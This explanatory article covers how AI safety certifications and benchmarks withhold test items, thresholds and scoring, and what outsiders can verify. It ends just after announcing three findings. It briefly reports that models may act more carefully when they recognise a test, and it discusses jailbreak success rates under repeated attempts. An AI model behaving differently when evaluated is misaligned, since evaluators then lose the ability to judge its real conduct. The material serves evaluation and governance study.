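# Closed AI safety standards: checking conformity when the full specification is not public

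## Safety standards, who checks them, and how their content is withheld

A safety standard is a document that sets requirements for judging a product, a system or an organisation. Engineers wrote safety standards for boilers and electrical wiring generations before anyone wrote them for artificial intelligence (AI). ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) describes as the world's first standard for AI management systems, dates from December 2023, and several commercial schemes are newer.

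A system conforms to a standard when it meets the standard's requirements. Conformity assessment checks whether it does, and the public usually sees the result as a certificate, a logo or a grade. A hospital that wants a chatbot for its patients can rarely test one properly, so it may trust one because it has such a mark. But the hospital often cannot read everything the mark is based on, because the standard's owner charges for the text, restricts who may see it, or keeps the tests secret.

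A system can meet a standard that is not good enough to keep people safe. An organisation conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, by putting in place policies and procedures for governing its AI, following the usual management cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. ISO contrasts this with looking at the details of specific AI applications. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate and still ship a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The auditor need not have made a mistake, because the audit covered the organisation and not the chatbot. HITRUST, an American certifier of information security, similarly warns that its AI certificate covers cybersecurity and that the holder must still deal with privacy, ethics and transparency.

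### Who does the assessing

A developer can assess itself (first-party assessment), a customer can assess the developer (second-party), or an outside body can do it (third-party).

Self-declaration is the cheapest of these, but its obvious weakness is that the developer assesses its own work. HITRUST's AI Risk Management Assessment consists of 51 controls (safeguards or procedures that an organisation is supposed to have in place). According to techUK (2025), a British trade association, an organisation can either score itself or engage an external assessor to test independently. Neither route leads to a certificate. A reader who learns only that a company "completed" the assessment doesn't know which route it took.

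In a customer assessment, the buyer asks the questions. A bank choosing a chatbot supplier might demand test results, send a security questionnaire, and write a right of inspection into the contract. The bank can closely examine the points it cares about, but the two companies normally keep the findings private. A smaller customer with less to spend gets less information from the supplier.

Third-party certification is supposed to solve that. A body that is neither the developer nor its customer examines the system once, and every buyer can rely on the result. In practice, the developer usually pays for the examination. The outside body may also build on the developer's own work. Under the *AI Foundation Framework* (2026) from the British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, the client takes a short course and then scores itself at its own pace. BSI then verifies the result and issues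 a report and a mark.

Even among third-party services the products differ a good deal. On 14 October 2026 BSI announced three AI schemes at once, and the account in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* shows that a customer gets something different from each:

- For high-risk biometric systems, such as remote face identification and emotion recognition, BSI follows a procedure laid down in the EU's AI Act. It reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. BSI is not yet a notified body, meaning a body that an EU government has designated to carry out assessments which the law requires. Until it is, the service prepares clients for the legal assessment and cannot replace it.
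- For applications that use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), BSI tests the finished product, with the client's own data, prompts and guardrails in place. The customer receives an evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement.
- For a single product's risk management, BSI judges how well the developer identifies and controls the risks. Successful clients get a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust.

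In *AI Performance*, an older BSI service, assessors use metrics from international standards to check whether a system meets its manufacturer's claims about performance, bias and robustness. The manufacturer in effect sets the threshold for passing, and a modest claim is easier to verify than an ambitious one.

### From scheme owner to public

Certification normally involves a chain of organisations. The scheme owner writes the certification standard and decides who may certify against it. An accreditor formally recognises an assessor as competent and impartial. The assessor examines the developer, and the developer shows the result to the public.

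ISO/IEC 42001 comes close to this textbook arrangement. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the text, and accreditation bodies recognise certifiers. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* names three bodies that have accredited BSI for this standard: ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in the United Kingdom. BSI audits the developer, and the developer puts the certificate on its website. The roles are still not fully separate, because BSI is also Britain's national standards body and has helped develop AI standards.

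In other schemes, one organisation fills several roles. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, which are systems that answer questions and also take actions through software tools. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Outside firms, including BSI, audit the paperwork and operational controls. HITRUST describes itself as a certification body, an accreditor of assessors and a harmoniser of standards. One organisation may do all of this well, but no separate accreditor oversees the scheme, so a member of the public who doubts the owner has one fewer party to turn to.

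The public also receives less information than the developer whose product is certified. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, runs an AI ethics certification called CertifAIEd, and IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes the steps. An authorised assessor agrees a risk profile with the developer and provides the criteria that fit it. The developer gathers evidence and writes a "Case for Ethics" arguing that the product meets each criterion. A separate certifier reviews the case, writes a detailed assessment report and grants the mark. The developer sees the criteria, the evidence and the report, while the public sees only the mark and an entry in IEEE's registry.

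### The parts of a standard

An assessor needs more than a list of requirements to reach a verdict. The full specification of a standard consists of its scope, requirements, test method, test items, scoring rule and pass threshold. The owner can publish some of these and withhold others, so a standard is often only partly public.

The scope of an assessment determines which systems the assessor judges, so it can decide the outcome. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 contains no definition of an AI agent, which leaves vendors to draw that line themselves and to choose the agents they submit. A company with one agent that meets the standard and five that don't could submit only the first and advertise the certificate.

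Requirements state what must be true of the thing in scope. For example, IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) includes requirements that users be able to opt out of the product and challenge the AI's decisions. Some of its requirements are mandatory, and others are recommended.

A test method is the procedure for finding out whether a requirement is met, and the test items are the particular questions or tasks that the procedure uses. In AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, testers send the chatbot prompts such as a request for bomb-making instructions. An ensemble of specialised language models then classes each response as violating or not violating a written assessment standard, and human raters check a small share of the responses. *AILuminate* (2025) describes this method publicly. The items are the thousands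 of individual prompts, and a person who fully knows the method still cannot repeat the test without them.

The scoring rule combines many findings into one result, and the threshold sets the result needed to pass. HITRUST (2024) publishes both for its AI security certification. The assessor scores the maturity of each requirement, and the client passes if the average reaches 83 in the ai1 version of the assessment or 62 in the ai2 version. An average lets high scores on some requirements offset low scores on others. If all 44 AI requirements apply and each is scored out of 100, a client that scored zero on seven and 100 on the other 37 would average 84 and meet the ai1 criterion. Such a case may be unlikely, and HITRUST's separate rules on gaps and corrective action plans might catch it. But outsiders could not have identified the possibility if HITRUST had published the requirements and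 withheld the scoring rule.

IEEE instead uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which 3 is the usual pass mark. Its specification allows a higher pass mark where an element carries particularly strong risk, and both the scale and the pass mark may vary between requirements. A reader therefore knows the normal threshold but not the one an assessor applied to a given product.

An assessment also leaves behind a report and the evidence that the assessor examined. For IEEE's requirement on opting out, the evidence would include the provision itself, such as a way to reach a human operator. For its requirements on predictable behaviour, it would include system logs and audit reports. A developer can truthfully announce that it has a HITRUST report on the security of its AI without having earned the certificate, because HITRUST still issues a "validated only" report when a client misses the AI threshold.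 IEEE similarly distinguishes products "assessed with" CertifAIEd from products that hold the full certification. A lead assessor working alone can produce the basic review behind the "assessed" logo, and IEEE says that such reviews do not meet the requirements for certification.

### Proprietary and closed

A proprietary standard is one that a private body owns and controls. A closed standard is one whose owner withholds at least one part of the full specification from the public. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and standards are often both, but a standard can be one without the other.

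An organisation can own a standard and still make it public. The clearest example is HITRUST, which asserts ownership of its 44 AI security requirements in the first lines of the document but publishes them on an open website, along with the 13 threats they address. IEEE goes further with part of its criteria, releasing them under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy them for non-commercial purposes. The same document says that it is not an IEEE standard, meaning a text that went through IEEE's consensus process; it is a certification criterion that IEEE owns. arc42's *AIUC-1*, a short note on a software-architecture site, warns that AIUC-1 is the project of a single small company. The scheme's requirements still appear to be public, since Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, goes through them by number and refers to comparison tables on the scheme's own site.

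Conversely, a government institute can keep its test questions secret even though no private owner is involved. For someone checking a claim of conformity, who owns the standard matters much less than which of the six parts are missing.

### Five kinds of closure

The mildest way to withhold a standard's content is to charge for it. ISO/IEC 42001 costs 225 Swiss francs, with a free preview of the opening pages. Anyone can buy it, but ISO forbids reproducing it without written permission, including on the internet or a company intranet. A journalist who suspects that a certified company has ignored a clause can buy the standard and check, but readers who want to check her reading against the whole text must each buy it too. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2025), a 50-page technical report from the European standards bodies on how to certify AI, is also for sale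 rather than free.

HITRUST doesn't charge for its main security framework, the HITRUST CSF, on which all its certificates are based, but it restricts who may have it. Under the version 11.5 licence (HITRUST, 2025), the only people who qualify are government staff and organisations or individuals that handle personal information and sell no security products or services. The licence expressly excludes security consultants and vendors, which is odd from the point of view of public scrutiny because independent security consultants are the people best able to judge the framework. Those who qualify receive a partial version that lacks some of the requirements, and they may not share any of it with outsiders or use it to assess anyone else. Assessors and paying subscribers get access through separate agreements.

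IEEE also restricts some of its material, but less strictly. Its ethics criteria have three levels, and the free specification covers only Level 1. The assessor gives the client the remaining criteria that apply to its product.

Redaction is a third way to close a standard. The owner publishes the document with passages removed, so readers can at least see that something is missing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a document setting out how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

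AILuminate is a fourth kind of standard, with public requirements and confidential tests. MLCommons publishes the hazard categories and the rules for judging responses. For each language, it has about 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that it keeps private for the official test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page, anyone can use a demonstration set of 1,200 prompts with an open-source evaluator. The full practice set is available under MLCommons' own licence, and developers can run it with an open-source evaluator or, online, with the private evaluator used in the official test. Developers may not publish results from either set as AILuminate results. Only the official test, which uses the private prompts and the private evaluator, gives them the right to publish under the MLCommons name.

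When Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of one of its Gemini models against confidential benchmarks in August, it justified this arrangement by saying that a model that has already seen the questions can produce a misleading score.

In the last kind of closure, the criteria exist only inside the assessing organisation, or nobody has written them yet. This kind is the hardest to notice because there is no restricted document to point to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frontier safety frameworks, is an example of unwritten criteria. Its original version, from September 2023, sorted models into "AI safety levels" and openly left level 4 undefined. Anthropic promised to write the criteria before it trained any model that reached level 3. At that time nobody, including Anthropic, could have checked conformity to level 4.

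BSI may use internal criteria to assess product-level risk management. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* names two sources for its approach, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Zeltser notes that the NIST framework has no direct certification path, and ISO presents ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance on managing risk. Since guidance does not set a pass mark, BSI must decide how much risk management is enough for a certificate. Unless BSI publishes that decision, a buyer could study both documents and still not know what the certified company had to do.

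### What the schemes publish

The table sets seven schemes side by side. "Payment or agreement" covers both the text and the assessment itself.

| Scheme | Owner | Free to the public | Needs payment or agreement | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Preview and description | Full text, CHF 225; certification audit | Nothing from a buyer, who may not repost the text |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Numbered requirements; comparisons with other frameworks | Audit and technical tests | Published accounts leave open whether the test scenarios are public |
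| Assessment of LLM applications | BSI | Description of the service and of the qualities it can measure | The assessment | The launch coverage gives no test items or thresholds |
| CertifAIEd | IEEE | Level 1 transparency criteria; usual pass mark; registry | Assessor licence, $999 a year; listing of an assessed product, $499 a year; upgrade to certification, $2,999 | Levels 2 and 3, which are absent from the free specification |
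| AI security certification | HITRUST | Up to 44 AI requirements; scoring rule; thresholds | Assessment and report credits; licence for the underlying framework | Full underlying framework, from anyone without an agreement |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Hazard categories; 1,200 demonstration prompts | Full practice set under licence; official test by arrangement | Official prompts; official evaluator |
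| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Text of the policy | Nothing | Many of the internal test items |

BSI promises that its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* will test against "defined, measurable criteria", and Biometric Update reports that the tests can measure the correctness, factual consistency, contextual relevance and toxicity of answers, as well as the quality of summaries. Neither description gives any numbers. The service may have no single threshold, since the customer receives an evaluation of strengths and weaknesses, whereas the risk-management scheme awards a certificate. If so, a company could truthfully advertise "independently tested by BSI" on the basis of this evaluation without its customers knowing the result.

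HITRUST appears to be the most open of the commercial schemes in the table because it publishes its AI requirements, scoring rule and thresholds. However, to earn the AI certificate, a client must also pass one of HITRUST's general security assessments, which draw on the licensed framework that security consultants may not download. An outsider can therefore read every AI requirement and the exact pass mark and still be missing a large part of what the certificate holder had to satisfy.

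## What it takes to verify a claim of conformity

A claim of conformity is verifiable for a particular party if that party can find out, with the information and access it has, whether the claim is true. For example, a licensed HITRUST assessor can read the full framework and check the client's evidence against it. An independent security consultant may know just as much about security but be unable to check the claim without the same access. A buyer therefore learns very little from hearing that a certificate is "verifiable" unless they also know who can verify it.

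Electronic voting researchers have had to define verifiability precisely, because ballots are secret and yet the losers must be able to accept the count. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) takes two definitions from Smyth, Frink and Clarkson. An election has universal verifiability if anyone can check that the outcome matches the votes in the collected ballots, and individual verifiability if a voter can check that the system collected her own ballot. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021), a paper on voting by post, adds collective verifiability, in which voters who cooperate can check more than any of them could alone. In its example, a single voter can reach only 50% confidence that the system encrypted her ballot correctly. By these definitions, an official AILuminate grade is not universally verifiable, because a hospital, unlike MLCommons, cannot check it against the private prompts.

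### Transparency, falsifiability, reproducibility and trust

Transparency is different from verifiability, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency means making information available, but that information may not be what is needed to verify a given claim. A developer could publish its safety policy and a long description of its training data and still leave out the pass mark. Conversely, an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be able to verify a claim without the public learning anything about it.

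Whether a claim is falsifiable depends only on the claim itself, so a claim can be falsifiable even if nobody outside the company can check it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that grew out of a workshop of researchers from industry, academia and civil society, defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. Its examples of developers' claims range from a promise to follow specified data protocols to a promise to act in line with society's interests. It's clear what would break the first promise, but much less clear what would break the second.

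Reproducibility means being able to repeat a test and get the same result. Two people who run AILuminate's demonstration prompts should get similar scores, but neither has reproduced the official result, which comes from the private prompts and evaluator.

Trust is an attitude towards the party making the claim. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* uses the word only for confidence based on evidence, though people also trust without evidence. A hospital may have good reason to trust BSI, but it is then relying on BSI's check instead of making its own.

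### Meeting a standard that may be a bad one

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) separates verification, which checks whether a system complies with a specification, from assessing the system's performance, capabilities or effects on society. Even flawless verification can be worthless if the specification is a poor one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise enough to check with a text search, but it has nothing to do with safety.

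Real tests can have a milder form of the same fault. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 prompts that an earlier study had used as examples of requests that break AI companies' usage policies. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly fine. A standard built on such prompts would penalise a chatbot for harmless answers. The researchers could find this fault because the earlier study had published its prompts.

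A threshold can also be inadequate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer in 0.9% of conversations meets a limit of 1%, but by this method it would give about 9,000 harmful answers in a million conversations. Measuring conformity cannot determine whether that is tolerable, because the answer depends on whether the harmful answers are rude jokes or wrong drug doses.

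### The compatible-specifications test

A public summary leaves out part of the full specification, so more than one full specification could lie behind it. Call a full specification compatible with the summary if it contradicts nothing in the summary. Then:

- The summary establishes conformity only if the system would pass under every compatible specification.
- It refutes conformity if the system would fail under all of them.
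- Otherwise it leaves the matter undetermined, and anyone who announces a verdict from the summary alone is guessing.

The "summary" has to mean what the public knows about the standard, excluding the developer's statement that its system passed. If that statement counted, only specifications that the system passes would be compatible with the summary, and any company could prove its own conformity by asserting it.

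Some specifications compatible with a public summary are absurd, so this criterion for verification can seem too strict. For example, if the summary doesn't mention language, the owner's test could be conducted entirely in Latin. An outsider can reasonably set such cases aside and conclude that the system *probably* conforms. But she is then relying on the owner to have designed a sensible test, and several sensible designs often lead to different verdicts.

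Suppose that the public summary of a standard requires "harmful answers in under 1% of test conversations". Suppose also that an outsider knows a chatbot's exact failure rates, which in practice she would have to find out. It fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and on 6% of adversarial prompts, which are written to trick it into misbehaving. The summary doesn't give the proportion of adversarial prompts in the test.

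If *a* is the adversarial share, the chatbot's expected score in per cent is

0.1 × (1 − *a*) + 6 × *a* = 0.1 + 5.9*a*.

| Adversarial share of the test | Expected score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.395% | Pass |
| 15% | 0.985% | Pass |
| 16% | 1.044% | Fail |
| 20% | 1.28% | Fail |

The verdict changes when the adversarial share *a* reaches about 15.3%, where 5.9*a* equals 0.9. The chatbot is the same in every row. A test designer could defend a 5% share as closer to normal use or a 20% share as a better check on misuse, and the summary allows both. So the outsider cannot tell whether the chatbot conforms, even though she knows everything about its behaviour.

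The same summary would be enough to check conformity for other chatbots, at least if the mix of prompts were the only hidden detail. A chatbot that failed on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 0.8% of adversarial ones would stay under 1% in any mix, and one that failed on 2% and 6% would exceed 1% in any mix.

### What counts as harmful, and how many tries

The mix of prompts is rarely the only hidden detail. The method for deciding which answers are harmful may also be undisclosed, and it can change the result. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected responses from two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, then scored the same responses with eight automated evaluators. One evaluator rated 1.9% of the 520 Llama 3 responses harmful, while another rated 7.7% of them harmful.

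The two evaluators disagreed with a human annotator in different ways. The annotator counted 26 of the 520 responses as harmful. The lower-scoring evaluator missed 16 of these, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The higher-scoring one flagged 34 responses that the annotator did not count, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The annotator was one of the researchers, so the labels are only a reference point, and some cases are debatable. For example, when asked for fake news, Llama 3 produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two evaluators flagged as violent and two others treated as parody.

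Even a single evaluator can give very different rates of harmful responses, depending on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues used one that scored each response from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. These responses would fail a standard with a 2% limit under the first cutoff and pass it under the second.

An evaluator's mistakes can change the verdict in the invented example too. In Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, the expected score is *t*α + *f*(1 − α), where α is the true harmful rate, *t* is the share of harmful answers the evaluator catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. With 5% adversarial prompts, the chatbot's true rate was 0.395%. An evaluator that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would put it at about 1.35%, changing the table's verdict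 from pass to fail. With 20% adversarial prompts, the true rate was 1.28%. An evaluator that raises no false alarms but catches only 70% of harmful answers would put it at about 0.9%, changing the verdict from fail to pass.

The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a different chatbot has a 0.5% chance of giving a harmful answer each time someone makes a request, and the tester counts the request as a failure if any of *K* tries produces one. If the tries are independent, the chance of failure is

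1 − (1 − 0.005)^*K*.

If a chatbot has a 0.5% chance of failing on each independent try, its chance of failing at least once is 0.998% over two tries, 1.49% over three and about 4.9% over ten. It would pass a 1% limit with two tries but not with three. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. They also point out that published failure rates are often shares of requests rather than answers. The phrase "test conversations" in the invented summary could mean either.

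Repeating a request can reveal failures that a single attempt misses. When researchers put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, an evaluator that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted no failures. When they repeated each request 100 times, the same evaluator counted failures on half the requests.

The formula gives too high a figure if the tries are not independent. If 0.5% of requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, asking ten times still gives 0.5%. With simple repetition and an average failure rate of 0.5% per try, the ten-try rate can therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.9%, depending on how the failures are spread across requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues made two versions of Llama 2 answer more randomly, the single-try rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the rate over 49 tries climbed. It climbed because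 more prompts had moved from almost no chance of failure to a small one. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than one who simply repeats the request, so publishing the number of tries doesn't fully describe the test.

### What a clean result on a hidden test proves

A developer might report no failures in 300 secret test conversations. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The usual shortcut for this upper limit is to divide three by the number of conversations, so no failures in 5,000 would put the rate below about 0.06%.

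"95% confidence" means that if the true rate is at or above the stated bound, the method will produce a clean run at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular chatbot has a 95% chance of being safe. A clean run also cannot show that the rate is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero for models with safety training, because harmful outputs are so rare. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to the upper bound.

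The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. The chatbot from the table fails on 6% of adversarial prompts, but it has about a 74% chance of a perfect result on 300 ordinary ones. The announcement and its statistics would then be correct, but a malicious user would still succeed about once in every 17 attempts.

The samples must be independent, too. If the test's author wrote ten questions and reworded each of them thirty times, the test has 300 prompts but may carry little more information than ten. Ten clean samples show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. An outsider who knows only the total would not notice the repetition, though it would be obvious to anyone who could read the prompts.

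She also doesn't know how often the developer took the test. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing a test of 300 fresh prompts without a failure. If the developer can take ten such tests and report only the best result, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40%.

A developer who stops testing when the results look good creates a related problem, because the ordinary bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of samples in advance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, present an algorithm that recomputes an upper bound after every test, and the bound remains valid whenever the developer chooses to stop. The bound limits the chance that the next output will fail in a way that no earlier output has, on the reasoning that developers can fix or plan for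 failures they have already seen. The guarantee applies to the mix of inputs the developer expects in real use. The tests can draw on a different mix, as long as the developer knows how the two differ. An outsider would need to know the stopping rule and the mix of inputs before relying on such a bound.

More samples won't help if a model is more careful whenever it recognises a test, because even 5,000 clean conversations would show only its careful behaviour. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warns that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the tested settings. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of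 evaluators, still counts evaluation results among the best evidence about the safety of AI models. A clean result on a hidden test is some evidence, but how much depends on details that the developer may not have published.

### Testing the product directly

An outsider who cannot see the standard can often still use the product. She can ask the hospital's chatbot about drug doses, try to get around its safeguards, and record its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues note that this kind of adversarial testing often serves as an "existence proof", because one dangerous answer is enough to show that the product can give one. That answer is dangerous whatever the standard's secret test method or pass mark may be.

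A single harmful answer can refute conformity if the published requirement is absolute, for example "the system never gives instructions for making a nerve agent", but usually not if the requirement is stated as a rate. A tester who finds fifty harmful answers in a week of trying has shown that they exist, but because she was looking for them, the rate on the official test could still be under 1%.

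To estimate a rate, she needs a proper sample, which may be more than one customer can collect. If thirty hospitals each ran 100 test conversations and pooled the results, they would have 3,000, a modest version of the collective verifiability that the voting researchers describe. If they tested ordinary and adversarial prompts separately, they could apply the compatible-specifications test. Rates of about 2% on ordinary prompts and 6% on adversarial ones would be strong evidence that the chatbot fails whatever the mix, provided that the standard's definition of harm is no narrower than the hospitals' and its evaluator is no more lenient. If the rates were 0.1% and 6%, the verdict would depend on the mix, so the hospitals would know the chatbot well but, like the outsider at the start of the worked example, could not tell whether it conforms.

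The product on sale may also differ from the one the assessor examined. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model and the software around it. If a product fails a test in November, that doesn't prove the version assessed in June should have failed. Brundage and colleagues also point out that developers may use certain dangerous systems only internally, or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails, and outsiders can't test either kind.

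Suppose a journalist asks a certified medical chatbot the same question ten times, and it recommends a lethal dose each time. She should publish the result, and hospitals should stop using the chatbot for dosing advice. The developer might reply that the chatbot still conforms to its standard, and could be right, because the question may be among the 1% that the standard allows it to get wrong, or medical advice may be outside the scope of the assessment. The journalist can warn patients without seeing the full specification, but she would need it to dispute the developer's claim.

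## What a public summary can and cannot establish

Anyone checking a developer's safety claims about its most capable models normally has to start from the developer's published frontier safety framework and model reports. A model report, also called a model card or system card, describes how the developer tested a particular model and what the results were. Both kinds of document are public summaries, because they leave out some of the test items, thresholds or evidence behind the developer's decisions.

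METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati company G42.

### What readers can learn from the text

The easiest promise to check is a promise to publish something, because checking it requires no inside information. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of these companies that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

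Readers can also catch a company contradicting itself. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Readers could see that the card was missing even though nobody outside xAI knew how well the company had tested the model.

Readers can also see gaps in a public summary, but it is easy to read too much into them. Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a measurable bar for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). This establishes only that outsiders have no figure to hold the companies to, since OpenAI or Anthropic may well have one internally.

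Finally, a reader can compare two editions of a framework. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. In version 3.0 the threshold became "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI made similar changes between February and August 2025. It had committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but changed this to "may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outside testers attack its safeguards.

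### What the text leaves undetermined

Many frameworks describe their thresholds in terms like "meaningful uplift", meaning that the model gives real help to someone trying to build a weapon. Suppose 10% of novices in an experiment complete a dangerous laboratory task without the model and 15% complete it with the model. The success rate has risen by half in relative terms but by only five percentage points, and sensible evaluators could disagree about whether that is meaningful. The published wording is compatible with either judgment, so by the test in the previous section it doesn't establish whether the model has crossed the threshold.

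A numerical threshold does not necessarily let outsiders check conformity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. But Anthropic determines whether a model has reached it, and there is no public way to measure a year of AI progress.

A summary also can't show whether the tests were hard enough. Before a developer concludes that a model can't help with a cyberattack, it has to try seriously to get that help, as a determined attacker would. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its description of how it does this, the highest score of any company. The description makes it more likely that OpenAI's testers are competent, but it doesn't show how many days they spent on a particular model or what they tried before they gave up.

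A reader also cannot tell whether the company followed its own procedures. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. Stelling and colleagues scored this promise at 90% for precision, but scored Naver at 0% for sharing the results. Outsiders therefore know when Naver's tests are due but may never learn whether it ran them.

Even complete proof that a company had followed its framework would not show whether the framework is good enough. To judge that, a reader would want to know how much risk the company is willing to impose on everybody else. None of the twelve states this as a probability of a given amount of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

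### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They published their study of the twelve frameworks in December 2025, using the editions available that October, and revised it in 2026. The study is the most detailed attempt so far to grade these documents.

They worked with 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total:

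- Risk identification covers how the company finds risks, including new ones, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds at which it must act.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the monitoring of whether they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, who audits and what the company reports.

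Each criterion receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means adequate information with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two other researchers then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained.

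The scores combine by weighted average. Amazon, for example, scored 90% for defining its measures against the theft of its models and 50% for proving that they were sufficient. The weights are 60% and 40%, so Amazon's score for these measures is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. In a few places the team took the higher of two scores instead, so that a company could earn full marks through outside verification even if its own proof was weak.

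The table gives the revised scores, with the December totals in the last column. The ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total | Total, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
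| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 25% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 17% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
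| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 18.5% |
| Ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% | 52% |

The totals are low partly because the criteria come from mature industries. The ceiling is more informative because it includes only commitments that some AI company has already written down, and it is three times the median. The gap is widest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies without them could copy. In risk analysis, even the ceiling is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods a company would need may not exist yet.

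Three of their findings bear directly on what an outsider can check.

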